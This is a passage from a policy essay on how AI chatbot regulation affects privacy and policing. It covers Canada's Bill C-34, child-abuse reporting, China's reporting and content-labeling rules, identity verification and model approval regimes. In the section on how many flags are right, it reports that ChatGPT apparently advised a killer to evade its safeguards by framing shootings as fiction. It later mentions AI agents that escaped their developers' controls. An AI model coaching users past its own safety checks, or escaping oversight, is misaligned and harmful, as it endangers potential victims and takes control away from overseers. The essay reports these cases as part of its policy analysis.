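Other clauses are mandatory. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell the commission what criteria they use for police referrals, "if any", how many they made and to which forces. They would publish most of this, but not the circumstances of each referral. The government could add measures for such emergencies by regulation, and that power looks broad enough to make reporting compulsory later.

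The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, and it exempts private messages on social media. A conversation between two people on Discord would probably fall under that exemption, but a conversation with ChatGPT would not. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the exemption would cover the messages in which the killer and another person compared targets.

Critics think the voluntary parts will not stay voluntary in practice. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions points to unclear obligations backed by penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company facing such penalties has a strong reason to send the police private chats that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. It risks almost nothing by reporting a harmless user, but faces lawsuits and perhaps a fine if it fails to report a killer.

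Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's October 19 legal review of its own bill, identifies the rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that the bill may affect, including freedom of expression, liberty, equality and protection against unreasonable search. The review notes that freedom of expression does not cover violence or threats of violence. Freedom of expression does protect a short story about a shooting or an angry question about one. Any law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

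Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms restrains the government, so a company that reads its own users' chats and calls the police is not obviously carrying out a state search. Courts ask whether a private party would have acted the same way without the state's involvement. The more closely official guidelines dictate what a company looks for and sends, the easier it is for a defendant to argue that the company was working for the police.

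Supporters want the bill passed quickly, and some want it to do more. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety group, as saying that the bill's effectiveness depends on how officials work out the details. Parliament had not passed it by November 19, when a pediatrician and other experts were still urging members to pass it, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

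### How many flags are right

The case for a lower threshold is that an unnecessary police visit does far less harm than a massacre. Whether this justifies a lower threshold depends on how many unnecessary visits it takes to prevent one attack. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other users would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms.

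*share of flags that are right = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms) = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%*

The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent, because planners are so rare. For half the flags to be right, it could flag only about one in 11 million innocent users.

Human review helps a lot. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real cases, they send the police 81 planners and about 100 innocent people. A country with careful police might accept that. But working from text limits reviewers' accuracy, since a novelist and a killer may type the same sentence. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. Reviewers will miss people who use that trick if they disregard anything presented as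 fiction, but otherwise they will report writers.

Now suppose that the law makes it a crime to insult the state, and one user in 1,000 does so. The same detector, with the same error rates, looks superb:

| Offense (invented figures) | Offenders | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 100 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Insulting the state | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | about 10,000 | 98.9% |

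No single country has a billion users, but the proportions are the same in a country with ten million, where the detector would correctly flag 9,000 people for insulting the state.

Making the detector more accurate can reduce the harm in the first row, but it increases the harm in the second. Raising the detection rate there from 90% to 99% would expose another 90,000 people to punishment for protected conduct. Only about 1% of the people flagged are false alarms, the usual worry about such systems, so audits of error rates would find almost nothing wrong.

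### Child abuse material, the narrowest case

American law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for these reports. Since 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A large provider can be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for each later one.

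The definition of child sexual abuse images is unusually narrow and widely shared. Almost every country bans them, and possessing one is normally a crime in itself, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. Companies can also find known images by matching digital fingerprints, which produces few errors. Detecting new images, including AI-generated ones, requires software that classifies what a picture shows, and this software makes more mistakes.

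OpenAI reports child abuse far more often than violence. It sent more than 126,000 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier and 947 the year before that. According to OpenAI, the latest reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, or about one each. Growth in users and better detection probably explain much of the rise, so it is weak evidence that abuse is increasing. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI sends roughly 300 child-abuse reports for every referral it makes to the police.

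Companies still sometimes report innocent users. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google reported him and closed his account. The police obtained warrants for his data and read it. Fortunately, the investigator looked at the context before doing anything irreversible, and the police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

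American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it deliberately doesn't require them to search for it. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, whose searches need warrants under the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court also applied the Fourth Amendment in United States v. Wilson (2021), when it held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known material but no Google employee had viewed.

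Even this definition varies slightly between countries. The American reporting duty mainly covers images and video, while the definition in Canada's bill also includes some written and audio material. Most of the center's reports concern people outside the United States, so evidence reported under a duty enforced by American courts regularly goes to police forces that those courts do not supervise.

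### China's duty to report illegal activity

China's duty is much broader. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers someone using the service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict, suspend or cut off that user, keep the records, and report the activity to the authorities.

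The article does not limit this duty to violence or emergencies. Article 4 of the same measures bans content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, alongside terrorism, pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred. An essay in favor of Tibetan independence could therefore trigger the same duty as a threat to bomb a station.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, calls for providers to check what users type with keyword filters or classification models. If someone enters "illegal or unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider should suspend service or take a similar measure. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025, so these counts may have changed. Counting makes enforcement easy and predictable, but it doesn't account for why someone is asking, so a historian who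 asks about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre from several angles could quickly reach the daily limit.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Imminent and credible risk of serious violence | A police force that OpenAI chooses | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | No, guidelines |
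| US child-abuse law | Apparent sexual abuse or exploitation of a child | National clearinghouse | Yes |
| China's Article 14 | Illegal content or illegal activity of any kind | "Relevant" authorities | Yes |

The best-known police cases in China involve material that people had already published. In May 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong, whom they accused of using ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. The articles had drawn more than 15,000 clicks. Many countries would see a reason to act against invented disasters, but police suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague charge that Chinese police also use against activists and critics.

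The police found Hong through the articles, not through a report from an AI company. Public cases like this therefore provide little evidence of how often Chinese providers report private prompts. No Chinese provider is known to publish a count comparable to OpenAI's.

Companies have their own reason to be strict, because their developers may go to prison for what users and models write to each other in private. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, according to Chinese press reports. The evidence included users' private conversations with the chatbot. The developers appealed, but whatever the outcome, the case gives other companies a stronger incentive to watch users than any fine in Canada's bill.

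### A threat where the police torture

Suppose a man tells an American company's chatbot that he will kill his sister on Friday. If he lives in Canada, the company should probably call the police. If he lives in a country whose police routinely torture suspects, a call might save the sister, but it might also lead to the torture of a man who was drunk, joking or writing a play.

The UN Convention against Torture forbids states from sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture, and it makes no exception for dangerous people. The convention binds only governments, and reporting a user to the police isn't deportation. But under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses wherever they operate, and giving a suspect's name and address to a police force that tortures people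 comes close to contributing to abuse. However, the sister also has a right to life, and she may have no other protection.

In the invented figures above, more than half of the people reported were innocent, even after good human review. In Canada most of them would have an unpleasant conversation with an officer, but in a country where police torture suspects, a false alarm could do harm as serious as the crime it was meant to prevent. That makes routine referral hard to defend there.

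Without involving the police, a company's chatbot can refuse to help, try to calm the man down and give him the number of a local crisis line. Staff might be able to warn the sister, or ask a trusted local organization to do it, although they would rarely know enough to find her in time. If none of this works, there is a reasonable case for calling the police when the threat is specific, the victim is identifiable and the date is close. The company should then send only the information officers need to protect her.

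Threats against officials or the state need a stricter rule, because the government is the supposed victim and its police also hold the suspect and decide whether the words were a threat. In these cases, a company should not volunteer a user's name to a police force that tortures, even though this means it will sometimes fail to report a real attack.

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge killings, OpenAI agreed to a direct contact with police, which was a sensible concession in Canada. Companies also have to expect other governments to ask for the same arrangement, including governments that jail their critics. Such a government could ask after an attack of its own, when families are grieving and the public is demanding action. OpenAI could refuse more easily if it had already published the conditions a police force must meet before OpenAI refers users to it.

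## Identity checks and labels that trace content to a person

A log or a referral is much more useful to the police when it includes a name. Many chatbot accounts show only an email address, which the user may have just created. To find the person, an investigator can get the IP address from the chatbot company and then ask the internet provider which customer was using it. Because this requires demands to two companies, a judge or a company lawyer has two chances to object, and the IP address may lead only to a café's wifi. If the chatbot company has already verified the user's identity, the investigator needs to make only one demand.

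An identity check also lets investigators join records from different services. People can create a new email address for every service, but they have only one face, and most have one passport and one or two phone numbers. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to start an independent union, books a train ticket in another app and messages his colleagues in a third. If all three companies have the same phone number for him, police who obtain their records can match them in minutes.

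### What each check leaves behind

A document check with a selfie usually leaves the most personal data behind. The user photographs a passport or driver's license and then their own face, and software compares the two. Whoever runs the check then holds, at least for a while, the user's name, date of birth, document number and a picture of their face. They may also hold a face template, which is a set of measurements that software can match against other photographs. A contractor often runs the check, so the record holder may be a company the user has never heard of.

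A service that checks a phone by sending a code learns only the number, but where the law requires people to show identification to buy a SIM card, the mobile operator can link that number to a name. More than 150 countries had such laws by 2021, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Since December 2024, Vietnam has required social media users to verify their accounts with a phone number or a national identity number before they can post.

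China also has a state digital ID. Under the Ministry of Public Security's rules on network identity, in force since July 15, 2025, people can apply for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to their identity. An app can use the number to confirm that a user is a real person without learning who they are. This protects the user from the app's employees and from anyone who steals the app's data, but not from the state, which runs the platform that issues the numbers and can match each one to a person.

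Age estimation software guesses a user's age from their face, or from how they write and when they are online. It can leave almost no record of who the user is, if the company deletes the photograph. In tests by the US standards agency NIST in 2024, the best face-based programs were wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to clear a 40-year-old but not to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so companies tend to ask people near the age limit for stronger proof of age. A 20-year-old may therefore still have to show a passport.

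| Method | What the service learns | Who else may hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | Name, birth date and face, or only a pass or fail | The contractor that did the check |
| Phone number | The number | The mobile operator, with a name if SIM registration is compulsory |
| China's state digital ID | A code | The state platform, which can match the code to a person |
| Age estimate | A likely age | A contractor, if it keeps the photograph |

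### Checks at Anthropic and in New York

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases". Users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what the company calls routine platform integrity checks. They need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, a contractor, collects and stores both. Anthropic can view the images on Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them. It promises not to train models on them and to disclose them only when valid legal process requires it.

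Storing passports at Persona and conversations at Anthropic is sensible protection against thieves, who would have to break into both companies. It protects much less against a legal demand. Anthropic sets the rules for the data, including how long Persona keeps it, so the police can go to Anthropic and perhaps to Persona as well. The help page gives no retention period. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists face templates among the data the company can collect. OpenAI also uses Persona for some of its checks, so one contractor handles identity records for users of two rival chatbots.

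These records can leak. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had submitted the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. Anthropic also gives appeals as its example of why its staff might need to look at a stored ID.

New York's legislature took more care over what happens to the data. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor signed the state's chatbot law on October 28, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including flattery, claims to be human and encouragement to keep secrets. A company can offer those features only after establishing, by a permitted method, that the user is not a minor.

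The attorney general can write detailed rules on the methods. Until such rules exist, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires companies to offer more than one. At least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the chatbot company. LaCasse describes this as a requirement for a method without government ID, which slightly overstates the requirement. A company could apparently rely on ID for every method, as long as in one of them a contractor checked the ID and never told the company who the user was.

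Companies must delete age data immediately after trying to establish a user's age, and can't use it for anything else. The deletion rule is more valuable because a subpoena can force a company to break a promise about how it will use data, but not to hand over a record it no longer has. If the rule works, all that remains is a note on the account that the user is an adult. The exception is data that state or federal law requires the company to keep, and a court order like the one in the New York Times case would test how broad that exception is.

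The law may affect many more adults than its title suggests. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, with exceptions for customer service and workplace tools, so it probably covers ChatGPT and Claude. One of the banned features is the use of personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier, which is much of what a chatbot's memory is for. A woman who wants her chatbot to remember her divorce would have to prove her age, unless the company turned that feature off for everyone in the state. Some companies might do so, because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

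### What China's companion rules require

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer service, work assistants or tools that answer factual questions. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), summarizes the rules as including "mandatory age verification mechanisms", but the actual text is looser than that.

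In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 12 requires providers to have users register "in accordance with law" and the user agreement, and supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 requires providers to take effective measures to identify users who are minors, while protecting their privacy, and to give people a way to contest the result. Neither article mentions an ID card, a face scan or a real name.

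Latham & Watkins trace the real-name duty to an older law, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect in January 2023 and cover services that generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Article 9 requires these services to verify people's identity by phone number, identity card number or the state digital ID before letting them publish. Phone numbers can be traced to names in China, where buyers of new SIM cards have had to submit to a face scan since December 2019. Most users would therefore be easy to find even if the companion rules didn't mention identification.

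Some of the new text protects users. If a user seems about to commit suicide, the provider must step in and call the guardian or emergency contact, but the article does not require it to call the police. Users can copy and delete their chat history. Providers can't give conversations to third parties without clear consent, "unless the law provides otherwise". That exception leaves the powers of the police and state security agencies intact, so the article restrains advertisers much more than the state. The list of banned content runs from encouraging suicide to "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that it rejects. People confide in AI companions more than in almost any other software, so the combination of state access and political content bans is especially bad for anyone whose opinions the party rejects.

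China's system identifies most adults but is less reliable with children. Users register with a phone or ID number, and children use an adult's number, while adults have little reason to borrow one. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two biggest apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their users' custom characters when the rules took effect. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sent those users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy states only that it "may" require age verification, and one trigger for its minors' mode is a user saying they are a minor. Even before the companion rules, Liu Xiaochun (2025), a Chinese legal scholar, noted that people still questioned whether the country's modes for minors worked.

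### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea, which had much stronger courts, tried a real-name rule. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, usually by checking the person's name against the 13-digit resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. People could still post under a pseudonym, but the site's operator knew who they were. The rule was meant to reduce online abuse, which many Koreans blamed for the suicides of several celebrities.

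The rule reduced malicious comments by only one or two percentage points, according to government figures. In a 2012 paper, Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti compared comments from before and after the rule. They found that swearing and similar behavior declined overall, but mainly among people who seldom commented, while the heaviest commenters behaved much as before. In 2009, Google refused to verify names on YouTube's Korean site and disabled uploads and comments there, though users could get around this by choosing another country in their settings.

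Being easy to trace was dangerous even in a democracy. In January 2009 prosecutors arrested Park Dae-sung, an unemployed man who wrote gloomy economic forecasts on the portal Daum under the name Minerva. They charged him with spreading false information. He spent about three months in custody before a court acquitted him. In December 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the offense itself, which protected other writers too.

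In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which people could not change as easily as a password. South Korea's real-name rule contributed by pushing the largest sites to verify and store identities, though Korean websites also had other reasons to collect these numbers.

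On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that the rule created a risk of data leaks. It held that the rule restricted anonymous speech too much for so little benefit. A separate real-name requirement for election periods lasted until 2021. South Korea took five years to drop the main rule, even with an independent court, a free press and a very large data breach all weighing against it.

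### Registered SIM cards

Compulsory SIM registration has spread much further, but the evidence that it reduces crime is weak. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, reported in 2016 that it had found no empirical evidence of a direct effect. Operators pay for registration and so have a reason to doubt its benefits, but Kevin Donovan and Aaron Martin, academics who studied its spread in Africa, were also skeptical.

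The most quoted example is Mexico, which began registering SIM cards in 2009. Between 2009 and 2010, extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. These figures make it hard to believe that registration helped much, but they don't show that it made things worse, because violence was rising for other reasons. Mexico repealed the law within a few years. In 2021 it created a second registry that included biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2022. A third scheme began in January 2026.

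Criminals can easily avoid registration by stealing a phone, buying a SIM card that somebody else registered, or using a foreign one. Sellers may also fail to check identities properly. After the Philippines made registration compulsory in 2022 to stop text-message scams, investigators told the Senate that they had registered a SIM card with a photograph of a monkey. Registration probably does help the police catch careless criminals, but it is difficult to measure how many because governments often introduce registration when crime is already rising.

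The effect of SIM registration on surveillance is clearer, and depends heavily on the rules for accessing the records. German authorities look up phone subscribers millions of times a year. In Breyer v. Germany (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the country's registration law by six votes to one, partly because the stored data was limited and independent data-protection authorities could review the lookups. Ethiopia also required identification to buy a SIM card, and the state owned the only phone company. In 2014 Human Rights Watch documented security officials confronting detainees with lists of their calls and demanding to know about particular contacts, with no sign that a court had approved access to the records.

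### Fraud, children and dangerous capabilities

The case for identity checks is strongest where people do serious harm by impersonating others or returning after a ban. In China, merchants used a deepfake of the actress Wen Zhengrong's face and voice to sell goods on livestreams. China Daily reports that platforms punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation. A seller who must register under their own name has more to lose. A document check might also have stopped Jesse Van Rootselaar from opening the second ChatGPT account that OpenAI missed, though she could then have used a different chatbot.

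Identity checks also let companies give some people more access than the general public gets. OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models for hacking tasks that it otherwise restricts. Few people need such access, the possible damage is large, and anyone who objects to the check can still use the ordinary product. Companies have published little evidence on how much misuse these checks prevent. Criminals can buy or steal verified accounts, so the checks probably deter amateurs better than professional criminals.

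For children, the better evidence comes from other online services. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. Search data don't identify who was searching, and some were surely adults who didn't want to show ID.

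China has limited minors' gaming time since 2019 and relies on real-name registration to enforce the limit. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined after the limit began. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed an effect on children alone, though a very effective limit should still have produced some visible change.

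Age checks can still help protect young children despite these results, because a nine-year-old is less likely than a sixteen-year-old to find a way around one. Moderately effective protection for young children may well justify a quick face estimate that the company then deletes. Keeping everyone's passport on file permanently is much harder to justify on this evidence.

### When a label leads to a person

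Labels apply to content rather than accounts. A label that names only the image generator traces an image only to that tool. But a label without an account number can still lead to a person if it contains a number unique to the file and somebody keeps a record linking that number to an account.

An older example is the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many color laser printers add to each page to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Although the dots don't contain anyone's name, an employer that logs its staff's print jobs can use them to find out who printed a leaked document.

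China's labels work in a similar way. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. The hidden label includes a content number and the name or code of the service that made the file. If the service keeps a list of which account received which number, the police can take a picture from the internet, read the label, ask the service for the account, and get a name from the account's phone number. The measures do not explicitly require such a list for ordinary output, but they in effect encourage it by telling services to share labeling information to help the authorities fight crime.

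A user, such as a film studio or advertiser, can ask for output without the visible label. Under Article 9, the service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labeling, but it must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The article waives only the visible label, so the file can still carry the hidden one. Because the logs identify the recipient, someone who wants to pass off a fake has a reason not to ask.

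Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates an article by Yu Yonghe, the bureau's head. Yu writes that labels make it possible to establish what is generated, "who generated it" and where. But he also says that the hidden label keeps details of only the last platform that distributed the file, to save platforms money, and that the rules encourage but don't require watermarks, which are harder to remove. Removing a label in bad faith is illegal, but this does little to help an investigator who has only a screenshot, which would usually lack the hidden label's metadata.

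Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires less information. Providers of generative AI must mark output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark doesn't have to identify the service, the user or the individual file. This duty began to apply in August 2026, with some extra time for systems already on the market. A company could still add an account number to its marks, but data-protection law would require it to justify doing so.

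| | China's labeling measures | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Service's name or code, content number and other production details | A machine-readable sign that the content is artificial |
| Visible label | The service adds one, and users must declare AI content when they post it | People and organizations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and some texts on public matters |
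| Output without a visible label | Available on request, with a log of recipients for at least six months | No log of recipients |
| Satire | No exception | Disclosure need not spoil the work |

In the EU, a satirist who makes an AI video of a president dressed as a baby has to disclose that it is artificial, but she can do so in the closing credits if that suits the joke. The president's office could learn from the hidden mark only that AI made the video. In China, a copy with its metadata intact could be traced to her account even if she sent it to a friend and a stranger posted it. If she posted it herself, the label would hardly matter for tracing her, since the platform would already have her phone number.

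Suppose a witness films police officers beating a demonstrator and uses an AI tool to blur bystanders' faces. If the tool labels the result as AI-generated, officials have an excuse to dismiss a true recording as fake, and the hidden number may help them find the witness. The EU exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the material, which should cover a blur. The Chinese measures themselves have no such exemption. They also require platforms to add a notice of "suspected" AI content when the platforms detect traces of generation, even if the poster has declared nothing, so a detector's mistake could discredit footage that nobody had altered.

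### The first year of Chinese labeling

Chinese companies complied quickly. Yu reports that within about four months the main AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items, and social media platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. The second number is smaller partly because most AI output is never posted. In an official survey a month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognize AI content. These are the government's own figures, and the survey did not test whether people could tell real pictures from fake ones.

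The first major enforcement action that the regulator disclosed came in February 2026, according to Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that 13,421 accounts were punished and more than 543,000 items removed, for violations that included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that in April regulators punished three platforms for labeling failures, with measures that included warnings and orders to fix the problem, and penalized the individuals responsible.

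Many of the cases would seem reasonable anywhere. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) reports on action against more than 98,000 accounts in May, some of which had posted unlabeled AI videos of dogs cooking and of primates defending their young from crocodiles. The same campaign covered missing sources and staged scenes, including scenes of delivery drivers facing discrimination. The regulator accused the accounts behind those scenes of inciting "group division". A staged video presented as real is misleading, but people should also be able to raise discrimination against delivery drivers. In September 2025, three weeks after the labeling rule took effect, the regulator had already shown its sensitivity to gloomy topics by starting a two-month campaign against content that spreads "pessimistic and negative sentiments" (Global Voices, *China's Cyberspace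 Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, 2025).

*China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes how, by June, the regulator had penalized accounts that used AI to invent stories about the armed forces. One account, seeking followers, made up a pregnant widow whose husband had died on a military mission. Others used AI to mock or distort the image of public figures connected with the military. Labeling the content as AI-generated would not necessarily have protected these accounts, because the complaint was partly that they had damaged the military's image. The satirist in the example above could likewise be punished for her joke even if she labeled the video correctly.

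A year after the labeling rule took effect, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a broader campaign had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals include cases of pornography, fraud, harm to minors and rumors, so they don't show how much of the enforcement concerned labels. They also overlap with the earlier campaigns to an unknown extent. Since September 1, 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, which are very short serials for phones, have also had to label every episode, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

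These totals don't show how many people the police found through a hidden content number, and it may be very few. Most of the published cases concern accounts that posted the material themselves, which the platforms could already identify through registration. The hidden number would matter more for someone who made a picture privately and lost control of it, but a press release about misleading animal videos is unlikely to include such a case.

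## Government approval of models and control of chips

A government can influence what a chatbot tells people by putting pressure on the company that makes it, without knowing who the users are. Safety rules aimed at companies can create that pressure even when they produce no data about users.

How much pressure officials can put on a company depends on what the rule lets them do. A filing only describes a model to a regulator. Pre-release testing lets officials try the model themselves, for example by asking it to help with a cyberattack. Approval gives officials the most power, because the company can't release the model until they agree. A filing works much like approval if the regulator has to accept it before the company can release the model.

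Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week, and officials can take as long as they like to test it. Each extra month of testing would cost the company about $200 million. If an official remarks during the review that the chatbot is unfair to the president, the company may quietly change the chatbot's answers to avoid a longer review, and it would have no written demand to show a judge. The official may also have a real safety concern, which would make the abuse harder to prove.

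A published standard, a deadline and written reasons all make this kind of pressure harder to apply. Court review helps too, but only if it is quick. Companies replace their best models every few months, so by the time a company wins a two-year case, there may be no demand for the model.

### Incident reports

Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two days for a first report if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk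 of death or serious injury.

A regulator mainly needs to know which model failed, what it did, what damage followed and how the company responded. The company's report might include a user's name if the user caused the incident deliberately or if the company attached a full transcript, but the company could usually replace the name with a number.

Requiring incident reports is therefore among the safer rules for the public, provided that "incident" means harm caused by the system. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, define the term more broadly. Network operators must report the more serious incidents within hours, and one measure of seriousness is how many people viewed or shared illegal content after an attack. A news site could have to report an attack in which hackers posted a banned slogan and did no other damage.

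American companies have voluntarily disclosed many of their recent incidents. At an event about AI agents that escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called such reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents". Arnold is probably right, because companies have a reason to leave out embarrassing details. But investigators would want logs, which can contain users' conversations. A law could limit investigators to the conversations involved in the incident.

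### Political content in China's safety tests

Chinese companies must include a self-assessment when they file details of their recommendation algorithms in the national registry. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the Cyberspace Administration published a first batch of filings in August 2022, from firms including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules for generative AI added human review of politically sensitive functions.

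A chatbot that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment before its public launch. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that set limits on users' "illegal" prompts, also described how to test a model's answers. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include discrimination, privacy violations and content that goes against "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. A separate set contains questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them.

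Another part of the test uses questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model can refuse no more than 5% of them. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question, and has to build one that discusses politics acceptably.

These numbers make China's standard more precise than many Western ones, and a developer can work toward them. The regulator has discretion over which answers are acceptable, and what it accepts can change with the party line. In principle, a Chinese company can sue an agency that refuses it a permit, but no major AI developer is publicly known to have sued over one of these assessments, perhaps because it would need the same regulator's agreement for its next model.

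### What the EU can order

The European Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks it finds, but it can release the model without waiting for approval.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must hear the company before imposing a fine. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

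Officials still have wide discretion. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and a Commission that disliked a chatbot's politics could probably fit its objections into one of those categories. It would have to defend those objections in public before judges it doesn't control, but a case could take years, and the company might give in before it ended.

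| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | Filing, self-assessment and test results | Documents, risk assessments and incident reports, plus access to the model on demand | Early access to the model, if the company agrees |
| Who decides | Cyberspace Administration | European Commission, through its AI Office | Security officials, and the Commerce Department for export controls |
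| Standard | Published tests that include political content | Published law with a broad definition of risk | Classified threshold and unpublished framework |
| Power to stop a model | Before launch | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | None under the framework, but officials have used export controls |
| Court review | Possible in principle | EU courts | Narrow for export controls |

### Voluntary review in the United States

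On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered, then have up to 30 days to assess each one before the company shares it with trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The public usually gets the model after the partners do. According to a Lawfare analysis, the order gives the work to the security establishment instead of the civilian standards office that had been testing such models.

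The order rules out mandatory licensing. On June 8, J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the administration couldn't lawfully have required approval without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. On June 12, the government used a different power.

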